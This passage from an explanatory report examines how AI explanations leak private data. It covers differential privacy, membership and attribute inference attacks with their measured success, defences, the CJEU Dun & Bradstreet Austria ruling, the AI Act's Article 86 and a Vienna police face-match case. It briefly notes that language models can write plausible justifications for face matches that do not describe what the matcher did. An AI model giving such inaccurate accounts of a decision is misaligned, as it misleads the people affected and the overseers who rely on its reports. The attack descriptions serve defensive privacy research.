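$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

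The number $\varepsilon$, called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probabilities. A smaller value gives stronger protection. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Developers usually achieve this in neural networks with a modified training method called DP-SGD. At each step, the software calculates how each record would change the model, limits the size of that change, averages the changes and adds noise. No single record can then have much influence on the finished model.

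The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let $S$ be the set of models for which the attacker says "this person was in the training data". The left side of the formula then gives the attack's true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate:

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible $\delta$, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of training records on average. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the formula gives 298%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. Ben Hmida and colleagues used budgets ($\varepsilon$) of 8 to 10. Their private models leaked much less through most explanations, but the guarantee did not rule out the 62.3% for Anchors.

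The protection also covers explanations. Patel and colleagues, as summarised by Oksuz and colleagues, point out that a calculation based only on a private model cannot weaken the guarantee for its training data. A hospital can therefore produce any number of heatmaps from the finished model without using more of the privacy budget.

Training a model privately does not protect other private records that the software uses to produce an explanation. ProtoDash, for instance, selects examples from a data set, so its explanations can show real patients' records if the data set contains them. Patel and colleagues developed a separate method to protect the data used to construct an explanation.

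The guarantee also does not cover people whose records were not used in training. Even if the insurer in the earlier Shapley example had trained its model with differential privacy, a reader of the explanation could still calculate the new customer's heart rate. Differential privacy hides whether a record helped to determine the model's weights, but the explanation applies those weights to the new customer's own data. Heatmaps of a new patient's scan raise the same problem.

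### What private training costs

Private training can make a model so inaccurate that its explanations are of little use. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trained networks with privacy budgets from 0.01 to 5. The table compares their accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

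| Data | Always the more common answer | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census | 76% | 85% | 74–76% |
| Reoffending in Florida | 64% | 76% | 63–66% |
| Hospital readmission of people with diabetes | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| Credit-card defaults | 78% | 75% | 38–69% |

None of the private models did noticeably better than always giving the more common answer. Allana and colleagues report that the explanations mostly remained as faithful to their models as before, judging by measures such as whether removing a supposedly important feature changes the prediction. But a faithful explanation doesn't help a patient when the model predicts this poorly.

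Other studies suggest that private training need not reduce a model's usefulness so much. In *DeepLeak*, the reduction was 2.5% to 10%. Huang and colleagues started with large networks that had already learned from public pictures and used private training only to adapt them to a new task. With privacy budgets from 0.5 to 8, most attacks on the explanations did no better than guessing. The models remained accurate because the networks had already learned most of what they needed from the public pictures. A hospital could take the same approach if a suitable public model exists. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the explanations remained useful.

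The effect of private training on explanations also varies by explanation method. In *DeepLeak*, it made integrated gradients 24% less stable on CIFAR-100, while most other methods became more stable. Liu and colleagues found that practical settings reduced membership inference but could seriously damage both classification and explanation quality.

Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, examined how the content of private explanations differs from that of ordinary ones. They trained random forests on records of income, credit, reoffending and student dropout. Each explanation is a list of conditions, such as a bill being below a certain amount. They compared the features in the two kinds of explanation using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists.

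With ten trees, the index was between 0.39 and 0.87, so some explanations shared fewer than half their features. With 1,000 trees, it was between 0.88 and 1. Much of this improvement comes from longer explanations, because lists that mention almost every feature are bound to overlap. The thresholds in the conditions also shifted by an average of 0.19 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. A customer might still learn that the size of a bill mattered, but be given a different target amount.

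Stronger privacy did not change these two measures, though the smallest privacy budgets reduced the accuracy of both the forests and the explanations. Membership attacks on the private forests were no better than guessing. But three of the four ordinary forests also resisted the attacks, so these experiments provide little evidence about how much protection the private training added.

### Noise against attribute inference

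The 2025 study by Allana and colleagues also tested three protective measures against attribute inference. Attackers tried to infer two traits per data set, such as sex and race, from explanations produced by SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

Replacing the training data with artificial records weakened the attack in only 48% of cases, and private training did so in 44%. In the remaining cases, the attack generally became more successful. This fits the limits of both measures, which protect the training records, while the attacker wants to learn about the person in the explanation. Even models that had learned almost nothing produced explanations that revealed people's traits.

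Adding noise to the finished explanations worked much better. It weakened the attack in 119 of 128 tests, by as much as 49.47%. On the hospital records, the largest reductions were 46% for gender and 43% for race. Noise calibrated using differential privacy had no consistent advantage over noise of randomly chosen strength, which is simpler but has no formal privacy guarantee.

Allana and colleagues found that the noise usually had little effect on faithfulness. This is surprising, because noise strong enough to hide someone's sex from a trained classifier should also disturb the other information in the explanation. The faithfulness measures may not be sensitive enough to detect the damage. As with *DeepLeak*, a test with the people who use the explanations would be more convincing.

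### Matching the measure to the risk

An organisation has to protect every output it releases. MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to a model's confidence scores, does not alter its heatmaps. When Liu and colleagues tested it, their explanation-based attacks still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885. A defence that works against one attack may also fail against another. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues review, altering explanations changed the success of a model-copying attack by at most 0.65 percentage points.

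Stored reports need protection even if the model is secure. Oksuz and colleagues recommend checking the identity of anyone who opens a report, giving staff access only to what they need, encrypting reports in storage and in transit, setting deletion dates and logging access. In a hospital, the treating doctor might see the full heatmap while the billing department sees only the decision. A hospital that keeps the original scan and the same version of the model can usually recompute the heatmap, so it may not need to store the heatmap.

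These are ordinary security measures. Oksuz and colleagues list them as proposals because none of the studies they reviewed tested them against explanation attacks. The measures are still the most direct protection against theft of a report, but they cannot help once a patient has shared it, which is one of the five ways an explanation can reach an outsider.

| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves open |
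|---|---|---|
| Training with differential privacy | People in the training data, if the privacy budget is small enough | The explained person's scan or record, other data used to construct the explanation, and copying of the model |
| Dropout and other ways to reduce overfitting | Some training records, without a guarantee | The explained person's record, which dropout made easier to recover from Shapley values |
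| Artificial training records | Real records from direct use in training, without a guarantee | Traits of the explained person |
| Differential privacy for the data used to construct explanations | People in that data | The explained person's record and copying of the model |
| Clipping, masking and noise on explanations | Training records against tested membership attacks; noise can also hide the explained person's traits | Averaging of repeated answers, and explanations that an attacker derives from predictions |
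| Noise on confidence scores | Training records against attacks that use the scores | Leakage through the explanation |
| Query limits and monitoring | Data and models against attacks that need many queries | Attacks with few queries or many accounts, and stolen reports |
| Access rules, encryption, deletion dates and logs | The explained person's data in stored reports | Reports that someone shares legitimately, and explanations derived from predictions |
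| A privacy test before publishing a stand-in for the model | People in the training data, if the owner withholds a version that leaks | Attacks discovered after people have downloaded it |

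## The Dun and Bradstreet ruling on explanations and other people's data

EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, so an organisation cannot always prevent leaks by refusing to explain. In the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22, a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to tell her and what should happen if the answer contains other people's data.

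CK had first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the check. The company went to court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to say more than it already had. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian court found this insufficient, and its decision became final. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused. It considered the company's answer good enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since the decision.

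CK challenged this refusal before the Administrative Court in Vienna. The court noticed that CK had been told her credit standing was very good, but according to the profile behind the refusal, she could not pay €10 a month. The explanation she received apparently did not describe the real decision. The court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose, then referred the legal questions to the EU court.

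### The relevant parts of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. It has binding articles and introductory recitals, which help courts interpret the articles but create no rights on their own.

| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 15(1)(h) | People can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them, and about its significance and likely consequences. |
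| Article 15(4) | The right to a copy of one's data must not harm the rights and freedoms of others. |
| Article 22(1) and (2) | Organisations may not make solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. |
| Article 22(3) | If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. |
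| Article 22(4) | These decisions may not use special category data, such as health data, without explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. Safeguards are required in both cases. |
| Recital 63 | Access should not harm trade secrets or other people's rights, but this should not lead to a refusal of all information. |
| Recital 71 | People should be able to obtain an explanation of an automated decision and challenge it. |

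Dun & Bradstreet only supplied a credit assessment, and the phone company made the final decision. This does not exempt Dun & Bradstreet from Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions an explanation, but Article 22(3) does not. Legal scholars had argued about this gap since before the regulation took effect in 2018. Richard de la Tour (2024) lists nine works on the subject in the opinion that advised the Court on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

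Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the recital is not binding and that Article 15(1)(h) covers only how a system works in general, not why it reached a particular decision. Selbst and Powles disagreed in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, which can require an explanation. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), doubted that a right to explanation would be much of a remedy even if it existed.

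The Court reasoned much as Selbst and Powles did. People cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so the Court read Article 15(1)(h) in the light of Article 22(3) and recital 71. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

The ruling settles that people have a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, but leaves open whether they have the same right when a human makes the decision with a model's help. Edwards and Veale's doubts also remain, since the ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court had decided in CK's favour.

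### What the explanation must contain

The Court compared the word "meaningful" in several language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean useful, the Romanian word means relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words emphasise importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. An organisation must therefore concisely and intelligibly explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data.

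Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand either. Even with a simple formula that contained a value for age, CK would still need to know how the company had turned her date of birth into that value. The expert therefore wanted the company to disclose which ranges of data receive the same value.

The Court also ruled that the complexity of a calculation does not excuse an organisation from explaining a decision. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. This need not expose anyone else if the software generates a fictional profile instead of showing a real customer's.

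The words "actually applied" matter because CK had already received an explanation that did not match the decision. The Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference between her real profile and the result it had attributed to equal weighting. The same standard would presumably exclude the written justifications that some language models produce for face matches, which can sound plausible without describing what the matcher did. It could also limit how much noise an organisation can add to an explanation to protect privacy, though this case did not raise that question.

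### Why checking one score requires other scores

The expert thought that CK should also be able to check whether the company's explanation was true, which would require comparing her score with other people's. According to the Court's summary, the expert said the company should provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule. Richard de la Tour describes a more intrusive list, with all the information on at least 25 comparable profiles that are not anonymised. The difference matters because scores are of little use for checking a formula without the data used to calculate them.

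One person's data are not enough to check a company's explanation of a score. Suppose a company gives each customer points for age and address and combines them into a score. CK has 4 points for age and 8 for address, and her score is 6. The company says it weights both equally. Her score fits that explanation, since 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, but it also fits formulas that use only age or only address. Seeing the score of a second customer, with 8 points for age and 2 for address, would help her tell these formulas apart.

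| Formula | CK's score | Second customer's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × age + 0.5 × address | 6 | 5 |
| 1.5 × age | 6 | 12 |
| 0.75 × address | 6 | 1.5 |

If the second customer's real score is 1.5, the company's explanation is false and CK's age made no difference. Testing a formula that adds up weighted values requires at least as many sufficiently different profiles as there are unknown weights. A list of 25 profiles could therefore test a formula with quite a few factors, but a more complicated model might need many more.

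Toma and Kikuchi used the same kind of calculation to work back from Shapley values to private inputs. Here, it would reveal the company's formula, so giving CK the list to verify her score would also let a competitor copy the model. The list exposes the other customers too. CK's data included her date of birth, address and sex, and a similar profile would usually identify someone even without a name. Replacing the address with a region would help, but CK could no longer check a factor that depends on the exact address.

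### Confidential checks by an authority or court

The Court did not give CK a right to the list. If a company believes that an explanation would contain trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests involved and decides how much of it the person may see.

The company therefore cannot decide by itself that its secrets take priority, and national legislators cannot decide this in advance for every case. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found that such a rule conflicts with the GDPR.

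Richard de la Tour had reached much the same conclusion. He thought an explanation should not normally include other people's personal data, but that anonymised examples of similar decisions could help someone understand their own. (Anonymising an example can be difficult, as the experiments with medical images showed.) He also proposed that the information be complete enough for the person to verify it. The Court did not include this requirement in its answer. It pointed out that people can check their own data under the general right of access, and that CK could use it to obtain her real credit profile.

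As a result, CK has a right to a true explanation but may have to rely on someone else to verify it. An authority is well placed to do so because it can demand all the data it needs and its staff have a duty of secrecy. It could also run invented profiles through the scoring system. This would expose no real customers, but it works only if the company still has the version that produced CK's score. A confidential check also depends on the people who carry it out, and the City of Vienna had accepted the company's earlier answer.

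The Vienna court also asked what rights CK would have during such a confidential check, and whether she should at least receive the other people's data pseudonymised, with codes in place of names. The Court gave no general answer and left the extent of her access to be decided by balancing the interests in each case.

### A wrong match at a stadium gate

The ruling concerns a credit score, but the same articles can apply to face recognition. Suppose Marta has a ticket for a football match, but an automatic gate does not let her in. The gate compared her face with photographs of people banned from the stadium and found a similarity of 0.71 with a photograph of Lena, above the match threshold of 0.65. Suppose also that a national law authorises the system.

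Marta's right to an explanation depends partly on what the steward at the gate does. If the steward carefully compares the two faces before deciding, the decision is not solely automated. But if the steward turns away everyone the gate rejects, Marta could argue, as in the SCHUFA case, that the gate's rejection is effectively the decision.

The stadium can explain the procedure without revealing anything important about Lena. It can tell Marta that the gate photographed her, turned the picture into a template, compared it with the templates of banned people and found one similarity score above 0.65. It can add that a lower score would have let her in. Marta then learns only that the software measured some facial similarity between her and somebody on the list.

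Marta's template is her own personal data, so she can request a copy if the stadium still has it. But a list of 512 numbers would explain no more to her than a bare formula. She also could not use it to work out Lena's template, because the similarity score gives her only one equation for Lena's 512 unknown numbers. The stadium should not give her Lena's template, because she does not need it and it may reveal traits such as wearing a hat or glasses.

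The heatmap is harder to assign to one person, because the software calculated even the map on Marta's photograph by comparing her photograph with Lena's. A bright patch over the eyebrows reveals little, only that this part of Marta's face resembles somebody on the list. But a caption that mentions a matching scar reveals that Lena has a scar. If the stadium provides a heatmap, it could therefore show only the one on Marta's photograph, without naming shared features. The law probably doesn't require a heatmap here, since Marta objects that she is a different person, not that the software looked at the wrong part of her face.

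Lena's photograph would be the most useful evidence for Marta, but it would also show her who is banned from the stadium. Staff can usually resolve the dispute without showing Marta the photograph, by comparing it with her and her identity card. If the stadium still insists that the photograph is of Marta, she has a stronger reason to see it. Under the Court's procedure, the stadium would then give the photograph to the authority or a court, which would decide whether she may see it.

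This procedure can fail when a match is false. It applies when an organisation believes that the information contains someone else's data, but the stadium's system has wrongly matched Lena's photograph to Marta. If the stadium trusts the match, it may answer Marta's request by sending her Lena's photograph and the details of the ban as if they were her own. The stadium therefore has to check who is in the photograph before it replies, and a proper check would also uncover the mistake.

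### When an explanation is sensitive data

Personal data is information about an identifiable person. The Court includes data that an organisation generates itself, such as a credit profile. A heatmap calculated from Marta's face is therefore her personal data if the stadium can link it to her, and parts of the explanation may also be Lena's personal data.

Some explanations also contain special category data, which the GDPR protects most strictly. This includes data about health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify people. The Court interpreted this protection broadly in a 2022 case from Lithuania, C-184/20. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including information about their spouse or partner, and that the authorities published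 the declarations online.

Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though the name is not sensitive by itself. The Court therefore held that publishing the name counted as processing special category data. The law firm Pinsent Masons summarises the test as whether the data can reveal something sensitive through comparison or deduction.

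By this test, an explanation can be special category data even if it never mentions a sensitive trait. A heatmap centred on a headscarf may reveal religion, and a gait profile that shows a characteristic limp may reveal an illness. The Lithuanian case does not establish how reliable a deduction has to be. A partner's name often supports a fairly confident conclusion about sexual orientation, whereas a classifier might predict someone's ethnic origin from a heatmap only slightly better than chance. If any weak clue were enough, almost every photograph of a face would be special category data.

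An organisation needs a specific legal exception to process special category data, even if it only stores them. A law that allows a stadium to match faces does not necessarily allow it to keep written explanations that mention headscarves.

Article 22(4) restricts the data on which an automated decision may be based. The gate uses biometric data to identify people, so the stadium needs either their explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Banned fans are unlikely to consent, so the stadium will probably need such a law, which must also provide safeguards.

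The article can make an explanation of a credit score especially valuable. Suppose a model lowers people's scores because of an address that reveals their ethnic origin. An explanation that names the address could help a customer show that the company broke the law, while a privacy measure that removed every sensitive clue would hide that evidence. The customer and the authority have good reason to see the full explanation, but the phone company that buys the score may need only the score.

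### Proposed changes to the GDPR

These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, set out amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), Article 22 would go from banning automated decisions, with exceptions, to allowing them under certain conditions. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

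The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have changed parts of the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early Council text appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. But the Council's later draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again addressed Article 22 and when automation is necessary for a contract.

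The proposal also contains two new exceptions for special category data. One would allow biometric verification, which compares a person with a single claimed identity, if the person has sole control of the biometric data or of the means needed for the check. This would not cover Marta's gate, which searches a list of other people. The June draft mentions measures that prevent the reconstruction of a face or other original sample from a stored template. An explanation that makes this easier would weaken that safeguard. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* notes that the EU's data protection authorities supported the idea of an exception for verification in February 2026.

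The other exception concerns sensitive data that remain in an AI system by accident. If removing them would take disproportionate effort, the developer could leave them in but would have to prevent the system from using them in its outputs or disclosing them. Explanations would presumably count as outputs. EDRi (2026) had warned in February that the proposed changes would weaken the protection of explicit and inferred sensitive data.

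The negotiators are also discussing when organisations may refuse an access request as abusive. A broad definition of abuse could affect people like CK, who want information to contest a decision. According to a European Trade Union Institute study, which Muna Turki reports on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

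EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds safeguards for the use of sensitive data in biometric verification and AI training, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations on the final text can begin only after that. As of December 2026, the GDPR's existing Articles 9, 15 and 22 still apply, alongside a separate right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act.

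## The EU AI Act's right to explanation and the choices for regulators

The right that CK won in court covers decisions that software makes alone. Often, a police officer, steward or clerk makes the final decision with a model's output on the screen. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some of these decisions. The right is narrow, and since the EU amended the Act in summer 2026, it has been unclear when people can start using it.

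### Who can ask for what

According to the official wording in the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask what part an AI system played in a decision-making procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. They ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than the company that built it. The deployer must have based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must also have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

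If Marta's stadium gate is on the list, the stadium can't refuse to explain just because a steward compared the two faces before turning her away. But EU or national law can make exceptions, which matters most for the police. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, so if the gate made the decision alone, Marta would have to rely on the GDPR.

An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. This objection is fair for credit scores, but Article 86 could add more in biometrics, where people often confirm a match before acting on it and the GDPR does not cover criminal investigations.

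### Which systems are high-risk, banned or neither

Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the biometric entries in the Act's Annex III. The bans are in Article 5, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act.

| Use | Status | Can Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd or a database for an unknown person | High-risk; live use by police in public places is banned with narrow exceptions | Yes |
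| One-to-one verification, such as comparing a traveller with their own passport | Outside the biometric entries | No |
| Sorting people by sensitive or protected traits, where this is legal | High-risk | Yes |
| Deducing an individual's race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | Banned, with exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired data and for some police work | Only for a use that the law permits |
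| Emotion recognition at work or in education | Banned except for medical or safety reasons | Only for a use that the law permits |
| Emotion recognition elsewhere | High-risk | Yes |
| Medical devices that look for disease | Often high-risk, but through Annex I | Generally no |
| Credit scoring, and pricing of life and health insurance | High-risk | Yes |

The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives a less obvious example of remote identification: software that searches media archives for selected people by face or voice. Marta's gate is a borderline case because the Act defines remote identification as working without the person's active involvement, typically at a distance. If Marta has to stop and look into a camera, the stadium could argue that she is actively involved.

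Biometric verification falls outside Annex III only if its sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A traveller whom a passport gate wrongly rejects therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86, even if they miss a flight. A patient whose X-ray a model misreads also has no such right, unless the system falls under another entry in Annex III, such as the one for emergency triage.

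The drowsiness detectors in Zhao and colleagues' examples do not count as emotion recognition, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. But if a haulage company used the alerts to evaluate its drivers, the Act's entry on monitoring workers could apply.

An Annex III system can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a minor preparatory task. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission interprets these exemptions narrowly in its May 2026 draft guidelines on the high-risk categories.

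### What moved to December 2027

The European Parliament adopted the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. These sections determine which systems are high-risk and what their makers and users must do. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it was not postponed.

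| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most of the bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50, including notices about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 6, 13, 14 and 26 for systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for high-risk medical devices and other products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

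However, Article 86 depends on rules whose start dates did change. It covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but Article 6, which makes the listed systems high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. An organisation could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so nobody can use the right. Someone who wants an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and that the legislators kept Article 86's start date while changing many others.

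The organisation can also argue that Article 86 does not apply to its system because of the system's age. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Taken literally, this excludes almost every system in use in 2026 from Article 86. According to the amendment's introduction, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, so a stadium could buy an old model of gate in 2030 and Article 86 might still not apply to it. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

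The organisation has the stronger case on the wording alone. But the exemption may have been meant mainly to spare manufacturers from redesigning existing products, and a court could decide that explaining a decision requires no redesign. Neither the amendment nor the Commission's page on Article 86 settles the question.

Even if the right already applies, people may not know when to use it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but that duty is also delayed until December 2027. The only notices required now concern emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and they do not cover face matching. Supervision is incomplete too. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in summer 2026, only a limited number of member states had told the Commission which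 authority was their contact point.

### What officers and stewards receive

Articles 13 and 14 are for the people who operate a system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The maker must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. If the system can produce information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe that too.

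A stadium that has to explain a biometric match to Marta needs this information. It can tell her the score and the threshold, but only tests of the software show how often a stranger scores that high. If Article 86 already applies, the stadium may have to answer her before the law requires the maker to provide those test results.

Article 14 requires human overseers who can understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or override its output. For remote identification, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although mistakes in these fields can be especially harmful.

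A second person helps less than one might expect. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare people with photographs. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and they did no better than students. If two officers erred independently, both would accept about 2% of such photographs. But face recognition software picks out people who look alike, so the same resemblance may well deceive both officers.

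A heatmap discloses little to these officers, since they already have both photographs. It could still influence them, because a bright patch over the eyes might look like independent evidence of a match even though it comes from the same model that may have made a mistake.

### Naming a trait that the system may not infer

An explanation can do what Article 5 prohibits. Suppose the stadium adds a language model that describes each face match, and it writes that Marta and Lena both appear to be of North African origin. The gate was meant only to identify people, but the added software has assigned two women to an ethnic group based on their faces.

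The Act exempts categorisation that is a minor part of another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The stadium would struggle to rely on this exemption, because the gate works without the description. It is less clear whether one sentence in an explanation makes the software a prohibited categorisation system. A stadium can avoid the question by stopping the software from naming such traits.

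A caption that mentions a headscarf is different because it describes clothing and leaves the reader to infer the person's religion. It may fall outside the ban but still be special category data under the GDPR, because the Court read that category broadly in the Lithuanian case.

The conflict is sharper when the model actually relied on a forbidden trait. Suppose an emotion-recognition system rates people of one ethnic group as angrier than others with the same expression. A truthful account of the main elements of a decision might have to mention ethnicity. Omitting it would deprive the person of the information they need to challenge the decision.

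A single heatmap is unlikely to reveal such a fault anyway, as attempts to locate signs of race in X-rays showed. The maker can look for the fault by comparing the system's results across groups. Article 4a of the amended Act lets makers and users of AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data would not suffice. The company could then tell an affected person that its tests found the fault, without having software guess that person's ethnicity.

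Article 4a bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data and requires the company to delete them once it has corrected the bias. An independent auditor or a later complainant may therefore be unable to repeat the company's bias test. A regulator could ask the company to keep the test procedure and the results for each group, which need not identify anyone.

### Who could check the police match in Vienna

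On 27 March 2023, police in Vienna arrested a man at a protest against a gas industry conference. He did not give his name, so officers photographed him. On 5 April they used commercial face recognition software to compare the photograph with the police's central identification database. The resulting report ranked a picture of him first, with a score of 91.15%. Prosecutors dropped the case in February 2024. He learned of the search only in April 2024, when the police answered his request for access to his data.

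The Austrian data protection authority ruled in July 2026 that the search was unlawful (JUSLINE, *TE Dsk Bescheid Beschwerde 2026/7/22 2026-0.396.500*, 2026). It accepted that the police could not have identified him by less intrusive means. But biometric searches also require legal safeguards for the people concerned, and the Austrian police law contained only a general permission to process stored data. Internal police rules could not make up for the missing safeguards.

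Although the decision does not concern explanations and the match was correct, the case is useful for asking who could have detected a mistake. The database holds more than 600,000 faces, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* by epicenter.works, the digital rights group that brought the complaint. If the software wrongly scored one stranger in 100,000 above its threshold, a search would produce about six false candidates on average. If the person were not in the database, somebody else would still rank first.

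The score of 91.15% therefore does not mean that the match had a 91% chance of being right. Someone checking the match would need both photographs, the threshold, the other candidates' scores, and test results for similar pictures and a database of similar size. A heatmap would help little, because a lookalike's face also has regions that raise the score.

The suspect could recognise a mistake at once, because he knows whether the stored photograph shows him. But the police might not believe him, and they have reason not to show him the other candidates, because this would reveal that those people are in a police database. His lawyer could ask a court to appoint an expert to compare the photographs and repeat the search with different software, but only if someone tells the lawyer that a search took place.

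The data protection authority could also demand the material, but the complaint concerned only whether the search was legal. The authority took 15 months to decide, which would be far too long for someone in prison. According to epicenter.works, another Austrian spent two months in prison after software wrongly identified him as the leader of a criminal organisation.

The ruling in CK's case would not have helped the man in Vienna either. The GDPR does not cover criminal investigations, and the EU's data protection law for the police does not include the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision. Article 86 could fill part of this gap, unless Austria makes an exception for the police. A new Austrian law permitting these searches could also require the police to record each match, have an independent person check it and tell the suspect about it.

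### Whether technical explanations help people object

The argument for transparency is strong in such cases, because nobody can contest a match they do not know about. Learning that the search had taken place helped the man in Vienna, but he did not need to know which parts of his face had raised the score.

Sebastian Bordt and colleagues make a broader case against technical explanations in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They point out that the person demanding an explanation and the organisation giving it often have opposing interests. Different methods and settings give different explanations of the same decision, and often there is no single correct one. The organisation can choose the explanation that makes it look best, and the person usually cannot prove that it is misleading.

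This argument is consistent with the disagreement between explanation methods described at the start. It applies mainly when the person receives an explanation but has no access to the model. An authority that can run the model could compare several methods, or change the input and see whether the decision changes.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people an imagined loan decision. Participants felt better informed when they were given an explanation, and saw the procedure as fairer when they could contest the decision. But the study measured opinions, so it can't show whether an explanation helps anyone overturn a wrong decision. Ud Din and colleagues found a similar gap between opinions and decisions in their review of medical explanations.

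Reasons are more useful for some mistakes than for others. Someone falsely matched by a face recognition system already knows that the match is wrong and needs a person to compare the photographs. With a credit decision, people may not know that anything is wrong until they see that the company used an old address or a factor the law prohibits. Emotion recognition is closer to the credit case, because a driver whom a system labels angry may want to know whether it reacted to a frown or a scar.

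### Five ways to disclose

Regulators can decide what an explanation contains and who receives it. The table compares five options from the point of view of the person the decision affects.

| Option | What the person gains | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
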